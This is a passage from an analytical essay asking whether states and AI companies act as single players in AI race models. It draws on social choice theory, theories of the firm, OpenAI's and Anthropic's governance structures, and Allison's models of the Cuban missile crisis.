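Independence is the least obvious of the conditions, but it matters for game theory. The Borda count, a voting method, violates it. With three options, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last none. Suppose Growth has 40 seats, Oversight 35 and Halt 25. Licence then gets 110 points, race 105 and pause 85, which is a consistent ranking. Now suppose Oversight decides that a pause would be even worse than racing, and changes its ranking to licence, race, pause. Race rises to 140 points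 and overtakes licence, although nobody has changed their mind about which of those two is better.

The choice also depends on which policies are on the ballot. With the original rankings, licence wins the Borda count among all three policies. If the legislature drops the pause, race beats licence 65 to 35. A country that chooses this way fails Osborne's test of consistency.

Weakening the demand for consistency doesn't help much. The philosopher Allan Gibbard studied methods that keep strict preferences transitive but let indifference be intransitive. He found that any such method that meets Arrow's other requirements gives a veto to each member of some set. The group strictly prefers one option to another only when all the veto-holders do. Suppose Growth and Halt hold the vetoes. They agree only that race is better than licence, so the country has no strict preference between race and pause.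 If its companies are already racing, they will probably continue, and from abroad this deadlock will look just like a decision to race.

For modelling an AI race, Arrow's theorem implies only that no method of combining rankings is guaranteed to work for every possible set of them. A particular country's factions may still have rankings that combine without trouble. The political scientist William Riker drew a stronger conclusion from the theorem, that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea.

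The theorem also doesn't apply to a choice between two options, and many AI race models let each side choose only between racing and pacing. A majority vote between two actions can tie but can't cycle. If majorities decide, even a divided country therefore has a definite best reply to each of its rival's actions. Cycles become possible when the modeller adds a third action, such as licensing or sabotaging the rival.

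Arrow also used only rankings, which carry no information about how strongly people feel. Suppose the factions scored the policies out of 10 instead:

| | Race | Licence | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Oversight | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Halt | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 11 | 19 | 15 |

The factions' rankings are the same as before, but the totals put licence first, pause second and race last, so there is no longer a cycle. Adding points works only if a point means the same to each faction. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's, and the factions would have a reason to exaggerate their scores. A modeller who assigns the United States a loss of 3 from a catastrophe has either added up the factions' scores without saying so or used one person's estimate.

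### Rational ministers, irrational cabinet

A player needs beliefs as well as preferences, and a group's beliefs can also contradict each other. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with a court of three judges who must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. A cabinet deciding whether to pause AI development can face the same problem. Suppose all three ministers agree that the country should pause if, and only if, the next AI models are dangerous and the rival country would also keep to a pause.

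| | Are the models dangerous? | Would the rival keep to a pause? | Should the country pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science minister | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defence minister | Yes | No | No |
| Trade minister | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The cabinet votes by majority that the models are dangerous and that the rival would keep to a pause, but it refuses to pause. No minister holds this combination of views. The rival would wrongly expect a pause if it learned of the first two votes, and if it saw only the refusal, it would wrongly conclude that the cabinet thought the models were safe or didn't trust it to keep to a pause.

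This contradiction, called the discursive dilemma, can arise without any conflict of interest. All three ministers might care only about the country's safety and disagree only about the facts. In a starker example from List and Pettit, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They ask whether the danger is serious, whether the device would work and whether they can bear the loss. Each employee answers no to a different question and yes to the other two. A majority therefore answers yes to every question, but all three employees reject the purchase.

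Contradictions can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must vote on whether to cut other spending, and the majority may well refuse. A government that settles its policy on AI safety, chip exports and treaties in separate votes, months apart, runs the same risk.

List and Pettit proved a theorem that resembles Arrow's. They considered methods of combining members' views that accept any consistent set of views from each member, give every member equal weight and treat every question alike. When the questions are logically connected, as they are in the cabinet, no such method can guarantee a group view that is complete, contains no contradictions and includes everything that follows from it. Requiring a two-thirds majority doesn't solve the problem.

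Groups can still avoid contradictions if they give something up, for example by putting one person in charge. The country pauses if the science minister decides, but not if the defence or trade minister does. Those two have different reasons, so inspections of the rival might change the defence minister's mind, while the trade minister would need evidence that the models are dangerous.

The cabinet could also vote only on the two factual questions and let the decision follow from the answers. It would then pause, although two of the three ministers oppose pausing. But this gives the defence minister a reason to lie. By voting that the models are safe, that minister can create a majority for that answer and prevent the pause. The cabinet's official position would then be consistent, but it would mislead a rival that took it as evidence of what ministers think about the danger.

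The cabinet could also avoid the contradiction by leaving a question open, for instance by taking no official view on whether the rival is trustworthy. But AI companies can keep training models while the cabinet has no view.

### When one player is a sound model

The simplest case is a group in which one person decides. If a president or a founder can set the policy and make everyone follow it, the group is as consistent as that person. The modeller should then use that person's payoffs, which may differ from those of the country or the company.

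It is easy to pick the wrong person, because someone whose preferences always match the group's decisions may have no influence on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, who sits on a committee of three and adopts the views of whoever is sitting closest to him, so he is always in the majority. His preferences predict every vote, and he is a dictator in Arrow's technical sense, but a foreign government would waste its time lobbying him to change the committee's policy.

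A group can also be treated as one player if its members rank the options the same way. Even if only a majority share a ranking, majority voting will reproduce it. But members who share a goal may still rank the options differently, as the three ministers did. Members who all want the country to be safe will rank policies alike only if they also hold similar beliefs about AI and the rival.

Even members who disagree about both can form a consistent group if their preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options can be put in a line so that each member has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it on either side. Suppose the Halt faction comes to see a licence as better than nothing, and changes its ranking from pause, race, licence to pause, licence, race. The options now fit on a line from race through licence to pause:

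| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Race | Licence | Pause |
| Oversight | Licence | Pause | Race |
| Halt | Pause | Licence | Race |

Licence now beats race with the votes of Oversight and Halt, and it beats pause with the votes of Growth and Oversight. Pause still beats race. The majority ranking is therefore licence, pause, race, with no cycle. This is also Oversight's ranking, so a modeller could represent the whole country as one player with Oversight's payoffs.

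The economist Duncan Black proved the general result in 1948. If the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked along the same line, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking. The median voter's favourite ranks first, which is the middle one when all the voters' favourites are placed in order along the line. With an even number of voters, ties can make the ranking inconsistent, but adding an imaginary voter with a fixed ranking prevents them.

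The original rankings are cyclic, and Morreau (2014) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that a cyclic set of rankings isn't single-peaked under any ordering of the options. When rankings of three options are single-peaked, the middle option is never anyone's last choice, because each voter either likes it best or prefers it to the option on the far side of it from their favourite. In the original table every policy is some faction's last choice, so none can go in the middle, but in the new table licence can go there because no faction ranks it last.

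Treating a country as its median member is different from treating it as the average of its members. Suppose five ministers accept the RAND example, in which racing is dominant when its cost, *c*, is below 1.6, and they estimate *c* at 0.5, 1, 1.2, 3 and 20. If the rival paces, three of the five will vote to race, and if the rival races, all of them will. The cabinet therefore behaves like a single player with the median estimate, 1.2. The estimate of 20 raises the average to about 5.1, though it has no more effect on the vote than an estimate of 3 would. A modeller who used the average would wrongly conclude that mutual pacing was an equilibrium.

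Preferences about AI are more likely to be single-peaked if the only issue is how fast to develop it. But licensing also affects who controls the technology, so the Halt faction could want a pause and still rank licences last. The encyclopedia cites evidence from List and others (2013) that deliberation sometimes brings a group's preferences closer to a structure that prevents cycles. Even with single-peaked preferences, the median member's view prevails only if majority votes settle the policy, and an election can replace the median member. A country that threatens to race permanently if its rival races may therefore have a different median member by the time it has to carry out the threat.

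### The "as if" defence

A modeller could accept all of this and still treat a divided group as one player, by arguing that competition eliminates groups that behave incoherently. The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of this defence in 1953. He argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions rather than by the realism of its assumptions. We can predict an expert billiards player's shots well by assuming that he calculates the angles with advanced mathematics. He doesn't, but he wouldn't be an expert if his shots were much worse than the ones such calculations would produce. Friedman thought that firms similarly behave as if they maximised their expected returns, because those that stray too far from this go out of business. Waltz's argument that the international system punishes foolish states relies on a similar mechanism.

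If this is right, disagreement among a company's engineers, managers and investors doesn't matter, because companies that can't act coherently lose money and disappear, and the survivors act like a single decision-maker.

Three years before Friedman, Alchian (1950) explained in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* how such selection could work without any rationality. He imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be driving after a while, even though none of them planned a route. If somebody moves the petrol stations to another road, the pattern of traffic will change even if no traveller changes course.

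This supports predictions about which kinds of firm will become common, but it gives much less support to the idea that any particular firm is a rational player. Alchian stressed that survival requires positive profits, not maximum profits, and that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. So if every AI company is internally divided, competition may reward the least divided one, which could still be far from a unitary actor.

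Success can also be luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. After the first toss, each pair plays until the two players are level again. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and one player in each would have led the whole time without any skill. The survival of a few leading AI companies is therefore weak evidence that they make decisions well, unless we know how many started and what risks they took.

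The AI industry has some of the features that selection requires. Companies release new models often and compete for customers and investment, so a company that can't settle on a product or a price will soon suffer. It is probably reasonable to treat an AI company as a single profit-seeker when modeling its prices and products.

The selection argument applies much less well to the decision to race or pause before superintelligence. Few competitors are serious, so selection has little variety to work on. Even fewer of them are states than companies, and although a government with an incoherent AI policy may lose an election, the state will almost certainly survive. Waltz himself compared states to firms in markets with few competitors, where the market constrains firms but doesn't fully determine what they do.

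Learning from mistakes is also difficult. Alchian noted that trial and error leads to the best choice only if people can tell whether each trial succeeded and if every step towards that choice is an improvement. He gave the example of a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound, because it would first have to go down. He wrote that "Trial and error becomes survival or death" when the environment keeps changing, because people can't properly compare one trial with the next.

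Selection also fails when there is a catastrophe. It weeds out bad decisions when the harm falls on those who made them, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that can change speed, a disaster removes the careful firm along with the reckless one. Recklessness can also look like skill before any disaster happens. If a reckless winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, the figure Roussel and colleagues use for a racing state, it wins without one 85% of the time. Others would then see a successful company or state and might copy it.

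Even where competition selects among players, it may not favour those with the payoffs in the model. A company that ignored its own safety staff might grow faster than one that listened to them. It would then survive and might look like a very coherent player, but a model that gave it a large negative payoff for catastrophes would predict its behaviour badly.

Friedman's version of the defence has a further weakness, which the essay *A Tale of Two Classics* compares to a mistake in biology. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised others in their field for explaining traits as products of natural selection without adequate proof. According to the essay, a careful evolutionist might start with the hypothesis that a trait is an adaptation, but would then test it and keep other explanations in mind.

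A modeller can test the one-player assumption by checking whether a country's policy depends on how gains and losses are divided within it. Suppose a government taxes AI companies' profits more heavily and spends the money at home, leaving the country's total gains and losses from racing unchanged. If the country acts as one player that cares only about those totals, its policy on racing should stay the same. If the policy changes because the companies now have less to gain from lobbying, the modeller needs more than one player.

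## Why do AI companies not act as one player?

The tax test also works for companies. If an AI company is a single profit-seeking player, its decision to race shouldn't depend on how founders, employees and investors share the profit. Two long-established theories of the firm predict that the way they share it will affect the decision.

### A company as a set of contracts

In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) describe a company as a legal fiction that ties together contracts among owners, managers, employees, lenders, suppliers and customers. They point out that people often mistake companies for persons with intentions, though they rarely make this mistake about the wheat market.

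In a contract between a principal and an agent, the principal delegates a decision to the agent, who may want something else. Suppose a founder owns all of an AI company and considers spending $100 million of the company's money on an early launch. The launch would earn nothing, but the founder values the prestige at $60 million. He would lose $40 million, so he doesn't do it. If he has already sold 80% of the shares, his part of the cost is $20 million. He then gains $40 million from the launch, and the other shareholders lose $80 million.

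Investors who expect this will pay less for the shares, so the founder has a reason to accept restrictions when he sells. Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the total of what the owners spend on watching the manager, what the manager spends on reassuring them, and the loss from bad decisions that happen anyway. According to a 2025 retrospective, *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, Jensen's central idea is that people in organisations have different interests, that the conflicts are costly, and that some forms of organisation contain them better than others.

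The same arithmetic applies to the risks of racing. A chief executive who owns 2% of a company bears 2% of the fall in its value after an accident, but might get most of the fame for building the first superintelligence. This imbalance would disappear only if the accident were bad enough to harm the executive personally.

### A company as a coalition

In Jensen and Meckling's theory, the owners' wealth is still the standard for judging the manager. Richard Cyert and James March had already gone further in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), where they wrote, "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." They saw a company as a coalition whose members bargain over its goals and never completely settle their differences. The company attends to one goal at a time, so it may promise something to one group this year and something incompatible to another group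 next year. This works as long as the company has enough spare money to satisfy everyone.

OpenAI's treatment of its safety researchers fits this description. In July 2023 it promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on controlling superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic. A rival that took the promise as evidence of OpenAI's payoffs would have overestimated how much OpenAI was willing to give up for safety.

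An analyst using Jensen and Meckling's theory would predict a company's behaviour by looking at pay, shares and voting rights. An analyst using Cyert and March's theory would also consider who could do damage by leaving the coalition, information that no contract lists.

### Why an owner might want a manager with different goals

The split between owner and manager can help the owner as well as hurt them. John Vickers (1985) and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, showed that an owner who cares only about profit may earn more by hiring a manager who cares about something else. This is known as strategic delegation.

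Suppose two firms sell the same product. The price is 60 minus their total output, and each unit costs 30 to make, so the highest possible price is 30 above cost. The managers choose their output at the same time. A manager who maximises profit produces half the difference between 30 and the rival's output. If both do this, each makes 10 units, the price is 40, and each firm earns 100.

If both owners now reward their managers for sales as well, with a weight of 80% on profit and 20% on revenue, each manager acts as if a unit costs only 24. Each produces half the difference between 36 and the rival's output, so each makes 12 units. The price falls to 36 and each firm earns 72.

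Each owner still has a reason to do it:

| | B's owner rewards profit only | B's owner also rewards sales |
|---|---|---|
| A's owner rewards profit only | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| A's owner also rewards sales | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

If only A's manager has the sales bonus, A makes 14 units. B's manager knows about the bonus and cuts output to 8, because adding more to the market would hurt B too. Rewarding sales is therefore better for each owner whatever the other does, and the owners are in a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, the 20% weight is also the equilibrium when owners can choose any weight.

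The owners want only profit and the managers respond sensibly to their pay, yet neither firm behaves like a profit-maximising player. Someone who watched these firms might wrongly conclude that their owners value growth for its own sake.

The result depends on the kind of competition. If firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, Fershtman and Judd find that owners will discourage sales, because a firm that visibly commits to a high price encourages its rival to raise prices too, and both then earn more. The distortion disappears for a monopolist, which has no rival to influence, and fades as the number of firms grows, so it is greatest in markets with a few large competitors, such as frontier AI.

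The theory therefore doesn't imply that delegation always makes an AI race worse. In the RAND game with *c* = 1, racing is dominant, and each side gets 5 instead of the 6 it would get if both paced. Suppose the players are two companies, and each owner appoints a chief executive who is known to put the cost of a catastrophe at 3. The executives then face a coordination game in which they can both pace, which gives each owner 6. An owner who appointed a more reckless executive would gain nothing, because the other company's executive would see this and race, leaving both owners with 5.

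This works only if the appointments are visible and hard to reverse. An owner who could secretly replace a cautious executive once the rival had committed to pacing would get a payoff of 6.6. Fershtman and Judd similarly assume that managers know each other's incentives and that owners rarely change them. At AI companies, it isn't always clear who can replace whom.

### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

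OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control, and neither investors nor employees could vote the directors out. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Many of them were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt. Within five days OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

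A model that gave OpenAI the preferences of its legal controller, the nonprofit board, would have wrongly predicted that Altman would stay fired. The board had the undisputed right to choose the chief executive but couldn't enforce its choice. The groups inside the company, however, behaved much as game theory would predict. Microsoft's offer to hire the employees made their threat to quit credible, because they could leave without ending up unemployed or losing much of their pay. The board then had to choose between taking Altman back and watching the same people build the same technology at Microsoft, which had no nonprofit board. Taking him back may have been rational even for directors who cared only about OpenAI's mission.

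The New York Times reported that one director, Helen Toner, had told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. A board willing to accept that outcome could have ignored the employees' letter. So the result depended on the directors' payoffs as well as the employees' power, and outsiders knew little about either beforehand.

The crisis is weaker evidence about whether companies race or slow down. A law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that concerns about safety or the speed of development had not caused the dismissal. So nobody has seen what would happen if a board ordered a pause and the staff refused, though the episode suggests the staff could win.

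Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call boards like OpenAI's "mission guardians" because they can override investors for the sake of a cause. They compare OpenAI with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which had an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it. They argue that this arrangement harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what the guardians wanted. Two companies are a small sample, and an ice-cream maker is very different from an AI company. Still, the OpenAI case supports their general point that a guardian's legal power can backfire when the guardian depends on people who don't share its aims.

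### What the 2025 restructuring changed

OpenAI then tried to change its structure, which brought in more players. Its first plan, in late 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who are responsible for protecting charitable assets, had to decide whether to allow it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* urged them to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in charge. In May 2025, OpenAI gave up on ending the nonprofit's control, and in October it completed a different version of the restructuring.

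The business is now a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints those directors. At the time of the restructuring, the foundation owned about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest.

Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk*, a summary of Fried and Reiter's paper, notes that OpenAI's foundation keeps veto rights, so it could still clash with investors. Charitable or family bodies also control Hershey and Novo Nordisk, but those bodies want the companies to make money, whereas the OpenAI foundation's mission might require it to turn money down.

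The foundation has the power to put safety first, but its stake in the company gives it a large financial interest in not doing so. At the October 2025 valuation, its shares were worth about $130 billion, which it can spend on its charitable work only if the company stays valuable. A pause that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the foundation about $13 billion.

OpenAI left a veto over profit in place, which a pure profit-maximiser would not have done. The theory that firms pursue profit is better at predicting the direction in which OpenAI's structure has changed, because each revision has made it a more ordinary company for investors. Another revision could follow. Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

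### Anthropic's trust, founders and employees

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who choose the chief executive. Anthropic deliberately departed from this arrangement. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, states that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The filing's description of this duty doesn't specify how much of one aim is worth giving up for another, so a modeller can't derive payoffs from it.

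Anthropic divides the power to decide among several groups:

| Who | Main power | Claim on profits from these shares |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | None |
| Seven co-founders, through one shared holding | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | None |
| Ordinary shareholders | The other 49.9% | Yes |
| Employees, through a special class of shares | Votes on certain limited matters | None |
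| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them | Yes |

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the general vote, which the founders control, elects the other three. The trust has five seats, and its trustees appoint their own successors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four current trustees: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist.

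On paper, then, the trust's directors could order a pause by four votes to three, but the trust's power can be challenged. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, written before the October filing, Fried and Reiter described a "kill switch" that let a large enough majority of shareholders terminate the trust. They expected it to deter the trustees from "doing too much". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the new structure as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

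If he is right, the trust has to anticipate how the founders and employees will respond to its orders. Suppose its directors want a one-year pause, while the founders and employees want none but would accept six months to avoid a public fight. An order for a year would fail, so the directors order six months. The company would follow a clear and stable policy that was nobody's first choice. An outsider could predict that policy only by knowing how much each group would tolerate, and would learn little from the four-to-three split on the board.

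The trust's aims are also uncertain. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and the trustees' backgrounds make that plausible. The trustees may never want to order a pause that the founders oppose.

The textbook assumption that a company serves its shareholders clearly fits Anthropic poorly. The filing, as Lichtenberg quotes it, warns that ordinary shareholders generally can't affect the outcome of votes "regardless of how they vote". Yet Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to grow, whoever controls it. Zinner reports that it has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all on compute and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. It raised about $117 billion after costs from share sales completed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026), so it could survive a short pause. During a long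 one, it would still have to pay for the chips, even under a trust that cared nothing for profit. A modeller predicting how hard Anthropic will compete for customers over the next year can probably ignore the trust.

### Investors and suppliers that are also rivals

Race models usually assume that each competitor loses when another wins. Google competes with Anthropic in developing frontier models, but after the share sale it also owned about 13.4% of Anthropic, by Zinner's figures. Amazon, which also builds models, owned 14.6%. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI and bought Anthropic shares in November 2026.

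A stake in a rival makes winning less valuable. In the RAND example, coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and racing is dominant when *c* is below 1.6. Suppose Google counts 13.4% of Anthropic's payoff as its own. Google gains 8 by beating Anthropic but loses about 1.1 through its stake, for a net gain of about 6.9. It would also bear 13.4% of Anthropic's loss from a catastrophe. The threshold below which racing is dominant for Google therefore falls from 1.6 to about 1.2.

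The benefit is limited because Anthropic owns no comparable share of Google, so its threshold stays at 1.6. If *c* is 1.4, Google would pace if Anthropic did, but racing is Anthropic's dominant strategy, so both race. Cross-ownership would make mutual pacing an equilibrium in this example only if Anthropic also had a large enough stake in Google.

The calculation also treats Google as one player. But the people who run Google's AI laboratory may care much more about beating Claude than about the value of Google's shares in Anthropic, which another part of the company manages. Those shares also carry no general vote.

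*Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) shows the extent to which Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?* (Bishop, 2026) found that more of the spending goes to Google's chips and to SpaceX than to Amazon or Microsoft. These companies sell more when Anthropic trains bigger models. Chip sales therefore give Google a reason to want a bigger race, even though its stake in Anthropic gives it a reason to want a safer one.

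Some of the financing resembles the sales bonus in Fershtman and Judd's model. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue. A company that needs such money has a reason to seek revenue apart from the profit it brings. The motive is probably different from the one in the model, where owners reward sales to make rivals retreat. Lenders and investors often use revenue to check that a business is healthy, and Google hardly wants its own laboratory, which competes with Anthropic, to retreat.

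SpaceX is the most surprising of Anthropic's compute suppliers because it develops the competing Grok models. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the two companies' compute agreements at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end them with 90 days' notice, which can be given from January 2027 for the first agreement and March 2027 for the second. A rival that wanted only to win the race would never have sold Anthropic the compute, or would cut it off at the first opportunity. Selling makes sense if SpaceX values the income more than the damage it could do to Anthropic by withholding compute.

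Zinner notes that the suppliers' contracts with Anthropic give them rights their shares don't, but that the existence of these rights doesn't show that anyone has used them as pressure. We therefore can't infer that the suppliers already control Anthropic, and ordinary profit-seeking is enough to explain the deals. But one company's gain in the race can't be assumed to be its rival's loss, so any model that uses Armstrong and colleagues' level of enmity should set it below the maximum for Google and Anthropic.

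### Employees who start new competitors

The number of players can change too. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the employees' letter, left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's interim chief executive for part of the crisis, later founded Thinking Machines Lab.

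People who lose an argument about safety inside an AI company can leave and enter the race themselves. A model that treats the company as one player misses this, because it assumes the argument ends once a decision is made. Armstrong and colleagues' formula shows how such a departure could raise the risk of disaster. If the skill range is 2, enmity is at its maximum and no team knows its own skill or anyone else's, two teams take every precaution. If a group leaves one of them and forms an equally capable third team, the safety level falls to two thirds and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 33%. This happens even if the group left because it wanted more caution, since the model gives every team the same payoffs.

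Real founders have different payoffs. Safe Superintelligence announced that it would sell nothing before it had built a safe superintelligence, which removes some of the pressure to release products quickly. Anthropic sells its models in the same markets as OpenAI and needs the same chips. The old prediction about rivals has been fairly accurate in its case, since competition has pushed the two companies towards similar business behaviour, whatever Anthropic's founders wanted when they left OpenAI.

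Employees who stay also have influence because they could leave. A company that expects a pause to drive its best researchers to a faster rival will treat that loss as a reason not to pause. California law makes it very hard to stop them with a contract. Rijo reports in his article on the exhibits that Anthropic's employees lose their special voting shares if they join a competitor. Those shares carry no claim on profits, so the rule keeps rivals' staff from voting but does little to keep employees from leaving.

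### Can a founder make the company one player?

One reply is that many technology companies have a founder who can overrule everybody else. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* mentions Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap, who hold shares with extra votes. The arrangement is common. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

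The reply is largely right about Meta. If Zuckerberg wants to spend more on AI, shareholders can complain or sell, but they can't outvote him. A modeller should treat Meta as one player for that decision and use Zuckerberg's payoffs. OpenAI may also have become more like a single player after its crisis, since Altman returned and most of the directors who had opposed him left. But he had no controlling block of shares. His power came from employees who preferred him to the board, and he could lose it if they changed their minds.

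Anthropic is a less clear case because seven people control it. According to Lichtenberg, if no majority of them agrees on how to cast their joint vote, it is split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. Seven people always produce a majority when there are two options and everyone votes. With three options, they might divide three, two and two, and the public shareholders, whose votes normally can't decide anything, would then affect the result.

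Founder control also makes the player's goals harder to identify. Each of Anthropic's co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the sale price of $83 a share, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If the company's value halved, a founder who had kept every share would lose about $10 billion, while one who had fulfilled the pledge would lose about $2 billion and have the same say in the controlling vote. Financial incentives then explain less of that founder's choices, and beliefs about AI, loyalty to colleagues and the wish to be first may count for more. By Jensen and Meckling's reasoning, shareholders should worry about this. People who fear a race might or might not welcome it, depending on the founder.

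Even a founder with full voting control can only decide things that don't need anyone else's consent. Zuckerberg could delay the release of a finished AI model on his own, so a game can treat Meta as one player for that decision. If he paused training for a year, researchers could leave and suppliers would still expect payment, so the game would need at least those two groups as additional players.

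## Why do governments not act as one player on AI?

A US president has powers no company founder has, but more people can refuse him. Congress can reject his bills, courts can block his orders, states can pass laws he dislikes, and his own officials can delay. China's leader faces no opposition party or independent courts, but he still needs ministries, provinces and companies to carry out his decisions. Political scientists were studying such divisions long before AI, and their best-known case is the Cuban missile crisis.

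### Three explanations of the missile crisis

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Allison (1969), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, explained these events in three ways, and he developed the argument in his book *Essence of Decision* (1971). He imagines someone watching a chess game on a screen without seeing who moves the pieces. The viewer would naturally assume that one player is trying to win, but several organisations might each be moving their own pieces by routine, or several people with different aims might be bargaining over every move.

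In the rational actor model, a government picks the action that best serves its goals, so an analyst can infer the goals from the action. If the Soviet Union had wanted only to defend Cuba, a small number of medium-range missiles would have been enough. But it also sent intermediate-range missiles, which were more expensive and easier to spot. The analysts Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush therefore concluded that its main aim was to reduce the American lead in strategic nuclear weapons.

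In the organisational process model, much of what a government does is the output of departments following their routines. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred a small air strike on the missiles to a blockade. The Air Force started from an existing plan for attacking Cuba and proposed a huge bombardment that also covered airports and storage depots. Because American manuals classified the missiles as "mobile", planners assumed that only extensive bombing would be sure to hit them. That classification helped to rule out the small strike, and Kennedy chose the blockade. A week later, a closer look showed that moving the missiles would take six days, so a small strike was possible after all.

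In the bureaucratic politics model, policy results from bargaining among officials with different jobs, ambitions and views of the national interest. The Cuban missile crisis is an example. Congressional elections were due in November 1962, and Republicans had announced that Cuba would be their main issue. The administration was denying that there were offensive missiles on the island. John McCone, the director of the CIA, told Kennedy in August that he suspected otherwise, but few people wanted to hear it. In September officials kept spy planes away from western Cuba, where the missiles were, partly because losing a plane would have been embarrassing. Kennedy also promised in public to act if offensive missiles appeared. Once they did, he could hardly do nothing, regardless of how much the missiles affected American security.

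### When does a leader have to bargain?

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, argue that all three of Allison's models need substantial repairs. They object that he presented a weak version of the rational actor model, in which a government chooses its best option as if it were alone. *Essence of Decision* never mentions Nash equilibrium. The model's failure is therefore little evidence against game theory.

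They illustrate this with a game between an inspector and a cheat. The United States can inspect Cuba closely or casually, and the Soviet Union can place missiles there or not. The United States gets 1 if it inspects closely and there are missiles, −1 if it inspects closely and there are none, −1 if it inspects casually and misses missiles, and 2 if it inspects casually and there are none. The Soviet Union wants to place missiles only if the inspection is casual. For any pair of definite choices, one side would do better by switching, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. With these payoffs, the Soviet Union places missiles 60% of the time, which makes the two kinds of inspection equally good for the United States on average. A state that played this way might look divided or confused from abroad, but it would be a rational single player. The same could be true of a state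 that sometimes hides AI training from inspectors.

Bendor and Hammond also argue that simple routines can produce complex government behaviour. Chess, for example, has few rules but more possible games than anyone could play. Organisations can be more reliable than the people in them. If three independent teams each have a 50% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%.

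Bendor and Hammond's most useful criticism is that a president who appoints his senior officials and can dismiss them has no obvious need to bargain with them. They say he may need to if the officials have allies elsewhere, especially in Congress, who can make trouble for him, or if they know things he doesn't. Officials without either advantage can argue with him but will have to obey. On this reading, Kennedy made the main decision in 1962 himself, and his advisers may have argued because they had different beliefs about what would work, rather than different goals.

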